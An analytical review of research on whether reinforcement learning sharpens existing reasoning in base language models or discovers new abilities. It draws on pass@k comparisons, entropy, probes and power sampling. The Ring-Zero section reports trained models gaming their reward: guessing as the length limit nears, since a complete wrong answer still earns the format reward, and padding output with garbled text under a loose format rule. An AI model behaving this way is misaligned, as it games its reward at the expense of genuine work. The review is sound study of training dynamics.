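Liu and colleagues tested this by giving DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from the MATH dataset, using the R1-Zero template. The base model already produced reflective passages. One solution included "Aha!" at the point where it identified a usable trigonometric identity. Another, about Pascal's triangle, included the words "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

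Liu and colleagues counted such passages by combining a list of phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", with the judgement of another language model, GPT-4o-mini. They left "wait" off the list because it often appears in text that contains no reflection. DeepSeek's list included "wait" and even "but", so its count probably includes many ordinary uses of these words.

RL made reflection more frequent in R1-Zero than in its base model, but the size of the effect is unclear, partly because responses also grew longer. In Liu and colleagues' samples, correct responses averaged about 5,000 characters for R1-Zero and about 600 for the base model, an eightfold difference. If DeepSeek's five- to sevenfold increase in reflective words was measured per response, those words may have become no more common relative to length. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different questions.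 The rise of "wait" from almost no uses is better evidence of a change in style.

Liu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of R1-Zero's responses with and without reflection. They took the questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

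This result means that a growing number of reflective words is poor evidence of better reasoning, but it does not mean that reflection is useless. If the model tends to reflect after it has run into difficulty, its reflective responses start at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection may help the model explore during training, which their test did not cover.

### Text from other models in the pretraining data

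The base model could have learned to write "wait" and "aha" from people or from other language models. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the pretraining data as ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. But some of those pages contained answers generated by OpenAI models, and DeepSeek accepts that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly.

The company adds that the mathematics and code in the data exposed the base model to a significant amount of reasoning. It believes this exposure enabled the model to write plausible candidate solutions, and RL could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. This explanation is much closer to sharpening than the report's descriptions of reasoning emerging spontaneously are.

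DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff, two months before OpenAI introduced o1. If the date is right, the OpenAI text in the training data came from earlier models, which rarely backtracked or reconsidered their work.

DeepSeek also ran zero RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, too early for its training data to include output from o1. After about 10,000 training steps, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems and 18.1% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-following version. Zero RL can therefore raise accuracy without any text from earlier reasoning models. Worked solutions by older models, or internet forum posts in which people wrote out their false starts, may still have helped. The accuracy scores also do not show whether the model reflected more after training than before.

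### Ring-Zero

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a trillion-parameter base model, and to a smaller one with 104 billion parameters. They again rewarded correct answers and the required format. The larger model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems after 3,600 steps, and the smaller one reached about 72% after 5,200.

Only this first stage was zero RL in the strict sense. Tang and colleagues then collected the trained model's shortest correct solutions, had the model remove redundant passages, and fine-tuned the original base model on the edited solutions. Two more rounds of RL followed. On AIME 2026, accuracy was 84.2% after the first stage, 88.1% after the fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second round of RL. In the third round the model learned to work within short, medium or long limits, though its accuracy fell slightly.

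Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that RL first discovers reasoning patterns dormant since pretraining, then sharpens them.

The early rise counts as discovery under the practical definition, because 1,024 samples now included solutions to problems that the same number of samples had previously failed to solve. But pass@1024 can also rise because training makes rare solutions more common. If the chance of solving a problem in one sample rises from one in 10,000 to one in 500, pass@1024 goes from about 10% to 87%, although the base model could already solve the problem. Tang and colleagues write that RL cannot go beyond the knowledge a model gained in pretraining, and by "discovery" they mean making existing but unused abilities available.

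Other changes could have contributed to the curve. Early gains may partly reflect the base model learning the answer format. Tang and colleagues also doubled the response limit every 800 steps, from about 4,000 tokens up to 64,000, which allowed longer solutions. The later plateau could mean that the model had stopped discovering anything new, or only that the test had few problems left that it could learn to solve.

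In experiments on the 104-billion-parameter model, responses grew longer partly because of the training algorithm. They grew when every token counted equally in the update, but stayed the same length when every response counted equally. The growth occurred even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but brought little extra reward. With a looser format rule, the model filled the space after its answer with garbled text.

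**Five behaviours.** Tang and colleagues name five habits that they say the trillion-parameter model developed without explicit supervision:

| Name | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Signs of frustration, guessing or self-praise, such as "brain fart", "wing it" and "nailed it" |
| Structured formatting | Numbered steps with headings |
| Self-verification | Checks against the original conditions or known formulas |
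| Parallel reasoning | Several approaches to one problem within a single chain |
| Context anxiety | A guess in place of further work as the length limit approaches |

They illustrate these habits with individual solutions, which show that the trained model can write this way but not how often it does or whether the base model did too. Tang and colleagues suspect that the anthropomorphic phrases come from internet forums in the pretraining data, so the base model could probably produce them before RL. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step, which gave it some encouragement to number its steps. The researchers had needed a special reward to get structured formatting and self-verification from the smaller model. This suggests that scale matters, although the two base models may differ in other ways.

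The reward is the best explanation for context anxiety. A complete response with a wrong answer still earns the format reward, while one that runs out of space earns nothing. In the printed example, the problem is to count the triangles in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal. The model stops counting, mentions the time it has spent, and guesses 20. The correct answer is 110, because there are 121 pairs of one horizontal and one vertical line, and all but the 11 pairs that meet on the diagonal form a triangle with it.

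The examples also show that reasoning can be wrong even when it sounds confident or thorough. A passage headed "Genius Idea" contains the claim that two moves are enough to clear a chessboard, but flipping one row and one column leaves most of the squares unchanged. The example of parallel reasoning concerns a bride at a church door who steps forward for each of 10 red roses and back for each of 10 white ones, drawn in random order. The model's reasoning starts from the assumption that she must get ten steps ahead to enter, which would have a probability of 1 in 184,756. It later uses a formula for getting at least one step ahead and reaches 10/11, which is correct if the bride starts at the door.

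Tang and colleagues assessed the written reasoning in three ways besides checking the answers. They tested comprehensibility by having a language model compare their model's solutions to 90 AIME problems with those of four other reasoning models, and it usually preferred theirs. They tested reproducibility by fine-tuning weaker models on the solutions. Qwen2.5-32B scored 78.4% after training on 100,000 of them, compared with 72.6% after training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. They measured efficiency by counting tokens on the problems that all five models had solved. Their model used 6,368 on average, less than half as many as the others.

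These are reasonable measures of how useful the text is, but weak evidence about what zero RL produces by itself. The text is probably short in large part because the researchers selected short solutions for the fine-tuning stage. Only about half of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were mathematical, so the two training sets are hard to compare by size. Tang and colleagues conclude that people find the text easier to follow, but a language model's preference does not establish this.

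### What these runs can and cannot show

The two runs show that rewards for correct answers and format can turn a base model into a strong reasoner without first training it on worked examples. Memorised answers do not explain the result, because R1 also solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release. Memorisation could have raised scores on AIME 2024, which took place before DeepSeek's data cutoff, since DeepSeek admits that its filters could miss paraphrased test questions.

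These runs do not show how much of the result came from RL and how much from what the base model had already learned. DeepSeek reports only one full-size R1-Zero run, so how much results vary between repeated runs is unknown. The run used about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, excluding the cost of the base model. It had no control, such as the same base model trained for as long with a reward unrelated to correctness, or a second base model trained on data without reflective text. The second control requires full knowledge of the pretraining data, which outside researchers lack for DeepSeek's and Ant Group's models.

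DeepSeek's smaller experiments suggest that the base model matters a great deal. In early trials with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, responses grew longer but became repetitive, and accuracy on AIME did not improve meaningfully. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. DeepSeek concludes that zero RL needs a large base model, but it also succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, so size is not the only factor.

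The apparent size of the gain also depends on how researchers prompt the base model. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five sets of mathematics problems, where it averaged 7.9% with the R1-Zero template and 33.1% with no template. RL could bring the model to about 40% in either case, so the gain could be reported as about 32 points or about 7, depending on which baseline is used. DeepSeek's base model answered questions more often with the template than without one, so such a large distortion is less likely for R1-Zero. Even so, a different prompt might have raised the base model's score above 15.6% without any training.

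### The 2026 proofs as evidence

In 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models could not have copied this proof from their training data, because nobody had written it before.

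That makes the proof new to mathematics, but it does not show that the base model would practically never have produced it. Long proofs also make it hard to separate sharpening from discovery. Suppose a proof needs 2,000 correct steps, and a base model gets each one right with probability 0.99. It would complete the proof about once in 540 million attempts. If RL raises the probability per step to 0.999, the model succeeds about 14% of the time. RL would only have sharpened the individual steps, yet the complete proof would count as a discovery. These numbers are only an illustration, because real systems can correct their mistakes.

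To measure what RL contributed, a developer would have to give the base model the same problem with the same tools, proof checker and computing budget. Such comparisons are generally missing. The systems also differ from base models in more than RL training. For example, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026) describes a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) comes closer to a test of the model itself, because an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, without human input. If its base model failed even with many times the computing budget, that would be strong evidence of discovery in the practical sense. If the base model occasionally succeeded, RL would mainly have made a rare success common.

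## Comparing models before and after training

Outsiders cannot compare the base and trained versions of the systems behind the 2026 proofs, but they can compare those of smaller models with open weights. They give both versions the same problems and many attempts at each.

### Where the pass@k curves cross

Much of the debate goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, the paper compares five base models (four from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions that other groups had trained by zero RL. The base and trained versions received the same prompt, without worked examples, and made 128 to 1,024 attempts at each question in six test sets.

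The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved only 19 of those 23 and no others. Results were similar in programming and image-based mathematics, although the starting models there had already been trained to follow instructions or trained on R1's output.

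If the trained model has a higher pass@k than the base model at small k but a lower one at large k, training lowered the success rate on some questions. Pass@k for a single question always rises with the success rate per attempt, so a model that improved on every question would lead at every k. Suppose a base model solves each of two questions 10% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

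Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it at several points:

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

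Performance on new problems improved mostly in the first 150 training steps, and pass@256 fell mostly after that. On MATH-500, a separate test set, pass@256 was one point above the base model's at step 150 and later fell below it. The five other RL algorithms tested gave broadly similar results.

A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked whether the models' rare correct answers came from valid reasoning. On GSM8K, they checked every chain of thought that led to a correct answer on questions that a model got right in less than 5% of attempts. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 such questions, with at least one valid chain for 24 and 23 of them, respectively. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning. Of the seven hardest remaining problems that the base model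 solved, five had a valid chain and one was ambiguous.

They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability per token as its own more typical solutions. That test covered only two AIME problems, so it only weakly supports their claim that all the trained models' reasoning paths already existed in the base models. The pass@k results are much broader, but they measure only which questions a model solves, not how it solves them.

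### A longer run on less familiar tasks

The main counterexample is ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), which a team at Nvidia published in May 2025. The team argued that RL adds little in mathematics because base models have already practiced it so much, but can expand a model's abilities in less familiar domains. ProRL's second version trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate R1, so this was not zero RL.

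ProRL used GRPO with a KL penalty on distance from a reference model, but periodically reset the reference model to the current model. Each reset makes the current model the new P₀ in the formula for the optimal distribution. If training reached the optimum in every round, the weight on correct solutions would grow from e^(1/β) after one round to e^(m/β) after m rounds. The model can therefore move far from its starting point even though the penalty discourages large changes within each round.

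Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, later tested the models with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. At the largest budget, the ProRL model still led the base model on three Reasoning Gym tasks: a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a planning puzzle about moving boxes, and colouring a network of 20 points so that linked points have different colours. On these tasks, the result counts as discovery in the practical sense, at least up to the budgets tested.

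Other tasks in the collection showed only sharpening. On a harder graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while its starting model rose from 4% to 40%.

Across 3,404 questions from all the test sets, ProRL's second version solved 48 that its starting model never solved and failed on 175 that its starting model solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the team's argument about unfamiliar domains. But 113 of the losses were also outside mathematics, so the model lost almost three questions there for each one it gained.

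Too few samples per question may be part of the problem. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, reports that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 samples per question, and that progress resumed with 512. The paper's explanation is that, because probabilities must add up to one, an update that raises the probability of the correct solutions in a batch can lower the probability of correct solutions missing from it. Batches of 16 almost always miss a solution with a 0.1% chance per attempt, but 40% of batches of 512 include it.

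In their simulation, which had 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, no correct token lost probability once the batches were large enough. The real training run gives less clear evidence, because they also doubled the length of text the model could handle, and their main result is higher accuracy, not higher pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues had seen a smaller effect of the same kind when they raised the number of samples from 8 to 32, which improved pass@128, although the base model still scored higher.

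### New solutions hidden by losses

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard RLVR would lower pass@256 even if the model were learning to solve new problems. If a model solves a question in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 1. Even a true success rate of 2% would give more than 99%. Further training on that question can barely raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model writes.

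Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and most of these gains came early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

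In another experiment, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on questions where all eight samples were wrong. Standard GRPO makes no update from such questions, so they gave each wrong answer a fixed reward of −1. This lowers the probability of the sampled wrong solutions and shifts it to other outputs, including correct solutions that the model has not yet sampled. After this training, pass@256 was higher than the base model's on the harder tests.

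The full method, which gives most weight to such questions, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% (16 problems) to 63.3% (19 problems). On the three other test sets, it matched the base model or exceeded it by less than half a point. All these results come from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a similar pattern with an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model. On olympiad problems, pass@128 was 68.8% before RL, 69.9% after training on only hard problems, 67.9% after training on the full set and 66.4% after training on only easy problems. When they extended the hard-problem run from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model got worse at easier problems. But on problems the starting model had never solved, pass@128 kept rising, and it rose more than in the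 full-set run. Both runs were measured on the same problems, so luck in choosing them cannot explain the difference.

These results help to reconcile the findings of Yue and colleagues with those of ProRL. On familiar mathematics, a model has many existing solutions to lose and few new ones to find, while the reverse is true on an unfamiliar puzzle. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion using models with controlled training data. RL raised their pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had not covered heavily, and only if the training problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do.

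### What pass@k cannot settle

A model given thousands of attempts at an AIME problem can get it right by luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Blind guessing would find the answer with probability 64% in 1,024 attempts and over 99.9% in 8,192. Language models do not guess blindly, but one correct answer among so many attempts is still weak evidence that a model can solve the problem. Wu and colleagues report that, with 8,192 attempts, ProRL's starting model reached 93.3% on AIME 2024 and the first version of ProRL reached 83.3%. Some of this gap could be luck, because a model whose wrong answers are more varied is more likely to hit the right one by accident. Programming tests are much harder to pass by accident, and starting models overtook trained models there too as the number of attempts grew.

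A model that fails a question in all 256 attempts may still be able to solve it occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) calculates that its success rate is probably below 1.2%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700 after 8,192 failures. A question with a true success rate of 0.2% would look unsolvable in 60% of tests with 256 attempts, then look solvable in 40% of repeat tests without any training. Counts of questions gained through training therefore need to be compared with a repeat test of the base model. Similarly, a question that the trained model fails to solve may still be solvable, but less often than before.

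**Sampling settings.** A model gives every text some probability, but the usual sampling settings reduce some of those probabilities to zero. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which exaggerates differences between probabilities, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 95%. If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and an alternative 10%, the temperature changes these to 97.5% and 2.5%, and top-p then removes the alternative. As RL makes a model more certain, these settings remove more of its options, so some of the measured loss may come from the sampling procedure.

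Yue and colleagues partly tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. On one test set this took a temperature of 0.9, at which the 10% alternative in the example could still be sampled. The trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model at large k, so the sampling settings do not explain the whole loss.

### Falling entropy

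Researchers also measure the loss of variety as a fall in entropy, which describes how evenly a model spreads its probability. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each option. Four equally likely ways to continue a solution have an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

Cui and colleagues analysed why entropy falls during training in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). An update lowers entropy when it most raises the probability of choices that were already probable, a pattern called positive covariance. According to *ENVS* (2026), they found that this covariance stayed positive throughout training with GRPO, PPO and two related algorithms, so entropy kept falling.

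*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that entropy rises rather than falls if the improbable responses are the ones that earn rewards. RL could therefore make a model's outputs more varied for a while on a question where its usual answer is wrong. The fall in entropy during ordinary RLVR suggests that the model's preferred answers were already more likely than others to be right on most of the questions that drive the updates.

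*Exploration vs Exploitation* cites projects that deliberately minimised entropy and still improved performance, so lower entropy is not always harmful. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links a steeper fall in entropy to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

The result also depends on which entropy is measured. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProRL's average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model varied its wording or steps more but arrived at the same answers more often. For a question with one correct answer, that can be an improvement. Losing variety is harmful when it removes the only solutions that worked, and we can't tell from entropy alone whether this has happened.

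### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a model learns by imitating solutions that a stronger model wrote. Yue and colleagues compared RL-trained models with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which beat its own base model at every number of attempts k. Imitation trains a model on text it might never have sampled itself, whereas RL trains it on its own attempts.

Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 103,000 problems by both methods. On Minerva, the results were:

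| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | not given | 63.2% |
| After RL | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| After imitation | 36.0% | 66.9% |

On six test sets, imitation never reduced the number of questions the model could solve within 256 attempts, while RL reduced it on four. Both methods used the same training problems, but the imitating model also saw worked solutions.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a teacher's reasoning style from that of its knowledge. They trained small models on a stronger model's solutions, but only to questions the small models could already solve. Overall accuracy rose, but pass@256 did not, and accuracy on the hardest questions fell much as it did under RL. In contrast, a publicly released model trained on 800,000 of R1's responses gained coverage. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain to new knowledge, although the released model also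 learned from far more examples.

Another of their experiments suggests that RL does more than make the base model's correct solutions more frequent. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct solutions raised accuracy on new questions only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on correct solutions from its RL-trained version raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to the RL-trained model's 74.8%. The RL-trained model's solutions were not noticeably longer than the base model's, and they did not use words such as "wait" noticeably more often.

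Kim and colleagues infer that RL produced good solutions that were absent from the base model's output distribution. Their experiment shows that these solutions differ from the base model's typical correct solutions. But they used at most eight of the base model's solutions per question, so equally good ones may have existed but been too rare in the training data to matter.

The two methods also affect the variety of a model's solutions differently. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) drew 256 solutions to each of a set of competition problems from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and grouped solutions with similar text. RL reduced the number of distinct groups among both correct and wrong solutions, while imitation added correct groups and kept the wrong ones. Because the grouping compares sequences of characters, it can count two wordings of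 one argument as two solutions. Still, the result fits the common practice of imitation followed by RL, in which the model first acquires more solutions and then learns to avoid the bad ones.

### Changes inside the model

Other researchers look for the effects of RL in a model's internal activity and parameters. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 checkpoints from the RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions to GSM8K problems, for instance by adding 3 to a number. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell the corrupted solutions from the originals using the model's internal activations.

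They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random corrupted solution above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the added-3 error, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range no wider than the statistical uncertainty. Results for two other types of error were equally flat. As a control, they trained probes to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. These probes scored 0.93 at the final answer, so the method could detect change there, but they did little better than guessing at the intermediate steps.

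Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's answers without changing how it represents reasoning errors. However, their first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RL, so the probes would have missed any earlier change. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points during the period they studied, which left little improvement to explain. Probes also detect whether information is present, not whether the model uses it, and RL could teach a model to act on errors it already represents. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they take as a sign that the model already had the knowledge before RL, but the test had 128 questions, so the rise amounts to about three questions. The results cover a single small model and school-level arithmetic.

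Nguyen and colleagues asked whether RL builds new internal features or reuses old ones. They calculated how the starting model's output scores would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then extended these responses in a straight line to the full change that training had made:

scores after training ≈ scores before + (rate of response × change in parameters)

The KL divergence between the real model and this approximation was 0.04 to 0.125 for four RL-trained models, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by imitation. The close match for the RL-trained models suggests that RL mostly recombined features the starting model already had, which would help explain why problems that need different features improve so slowly.

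The six models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and their training covered mainly mathematics and programming. Three of the four RL runs started from models that had already had other training after pretraining, so only one allows a comparison with a true base model. The straight-line approximation also began to fail when Nguyen and colleagues trained for a long time on hard problems. The low divergence measures distance from the straight-line prediction, not from the starting model, so the outputs may have changed a great deal.

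Any small enough change to a network looks linear, and RL makes small changes. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that imitation changed the parameters 10 to 100 times as much as RL did. Part of the contrast that Nguyen and colleagues report may therefore arise because RL's changes are smaller.

Cai and colleagues also found that the changes from RL have a simple form. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix, they subtracted the base model's values from the trained model's and kept only the strongest rank-1 component of the difference, which is a table made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this replaces nearly 17 million numbers with about 8,000. They then scaled the component up to the size of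 the full change and added it to the base model.

Across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the simplified models averaged about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. The share of the improvement they kept can be lower, because this ratio includes accuracy the base model already had. For example, if a base model scored 60%, the trained model 80% and the simplified model 79%, the simplified model would have 98.75% of the trained model's accuracy but 95% of the gain from training. Models trained by imitation needed many more components.

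The tests mainly covered mathematics and measured accuracy, so they do not show whether the rank-1 change also reproduces the loss of coverage at large k. A simple change in parameters also does not imply sharpening, because the model still combines a rank-1 component from every matrix, and small improvements can add up to a discovery, as in the 2,000-step proof example.

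## Reproducing the gain by steering the base model

Some researchers leave the base model's parameters alone and change how it generates text. If such a change makes the base model about as accurate as its RL-trained version, it is a candidate for what RL taught. A common score is the share of the RL gain that the change recovers:

recovery = (accuracy with the change − base accuracy) / (RL accuracy − base accuracy)

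Some steering methods use only the base model, so when they score highly, they show that the base model already had the ability. Others use the RL-trained model during generation, and their success mainly shows where in the text that model has an advantage.

### Power sampling

If RL only sharpens the base model's distribution, it should be possible to define a sharper version directly and sample from it without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of every whole text to a power α and rescales the results:

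P_α(y) = P₀(y)^α / Z

They used α = 4, so a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, connect this to the optimum of RL with a KL penalty. If the reward for a text is β(α − 1) ln P₀(y), the exponential formula multiplies P₀(y) by P₀(y)^(α−1), which gives the power distribution. Power sampling therefore has the same target distribution as RL that rewards a model for writing text that was already probable under the base model.

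Low-temperature sampling also favours probable text, but it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start with A or B. A has one continuation, with a probability of 40%, and B has three, with 20% each. At α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it starts with A 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling squares the total probability of each first step, which gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it starts with A only 31% of the time. The power distribution therefore favours a step that leads to one very probable solution over one that leads to several less probable solutions.

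Nobody can compute Z, because it sums over all possible texts. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities. The sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts the new version with this probability:

min(1, [P₀(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [P₀(old)^α × q(new | old)])

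Here q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one. After ten proposals, the sampler moves to the next block. For a typical MATH-500 solution, it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A later version, *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), is up to ten times faster.

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO models trained on competition mathematics. MATH-500 tests the same kind of problem, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one attempt:

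| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
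| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from RL. Lowering the sampling temperature alone recovered 67%. Power sampling's large leads over GRPO on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct are weak evidence about RL, because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Power sampling also avoided one drawback of RL. With many attempts at each MATH-500 problem, it solved as many problems as the base model, while the GRPO model solved fewer.

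### Why power sampling works, and where it stops

Talwar and colleagues found that the samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. The acceptance rule mostly keeps whichever version of the text is more probable. They then tried a much simpler method, which writes 16 texts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of the four most probable. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with this method, compared with 70.6% with a recent power sampler and 63.1% with low-temperature sampling. Selecting probable text seems to be enough to produce the gain.

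Talwar and colleagues tested the power distribution by training models to match it. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers that were far too short. Each additional token lowers a text's probability, and raising probabilities to a power increases this penalty. A token with a probability of 90% reduces a text's weight by 10% under the base model and by 34% at α = 4. The instruction-trained version did not collapse, and its accuracy rose from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling to 78.4%. RLVR often makes solutions longer, so the power distribution at best partly describes its effects.

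Sharpening also cannot help when the model's wrong solutions are more probable than its correct ones. If a correct solution has a probability of 30% and a wrong one 20%, the correct one is 1.5 times as likely, and raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it about 5 times as likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the wrong solution becomes about 5 times as likely instead. This fits the finding in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the best exponent α differs from question to question.

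In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on harder problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it they had trained by zero RL with GRPO. The test was all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with up to 8,192 tokens per response. They removed copies of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the RL training data. RL raised accuracy on the full test from 10.0% to 19.3%.

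Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, scored 13.3% with a fraction of the computation. On the 2024 problems power sampling scored 9.6% and greedy decoding scored 16.7%. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base did slightly worse with power sampling than with ordinary sampling in both years. For the smaller model, power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22% and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%.

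On MATH-500, power sampling helped all three base models that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it recovered only 18% to 27% of the RL gain. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's result arises because Zhang and colleagues measured the gain against a baseline sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which already includes some sharpening. Karan and Du's figure falls from 87% to 61% when measured against low-temperature sampling. The RL runs also differed. In Karan and Du's experiment, GRPO lengthened the average MATH-500 solution only from 600 to 671 tokens, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it doubled the length of AIME responses, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500. Power sampling favours probable text, so there is little reason to expect it to lengthen responses that much.

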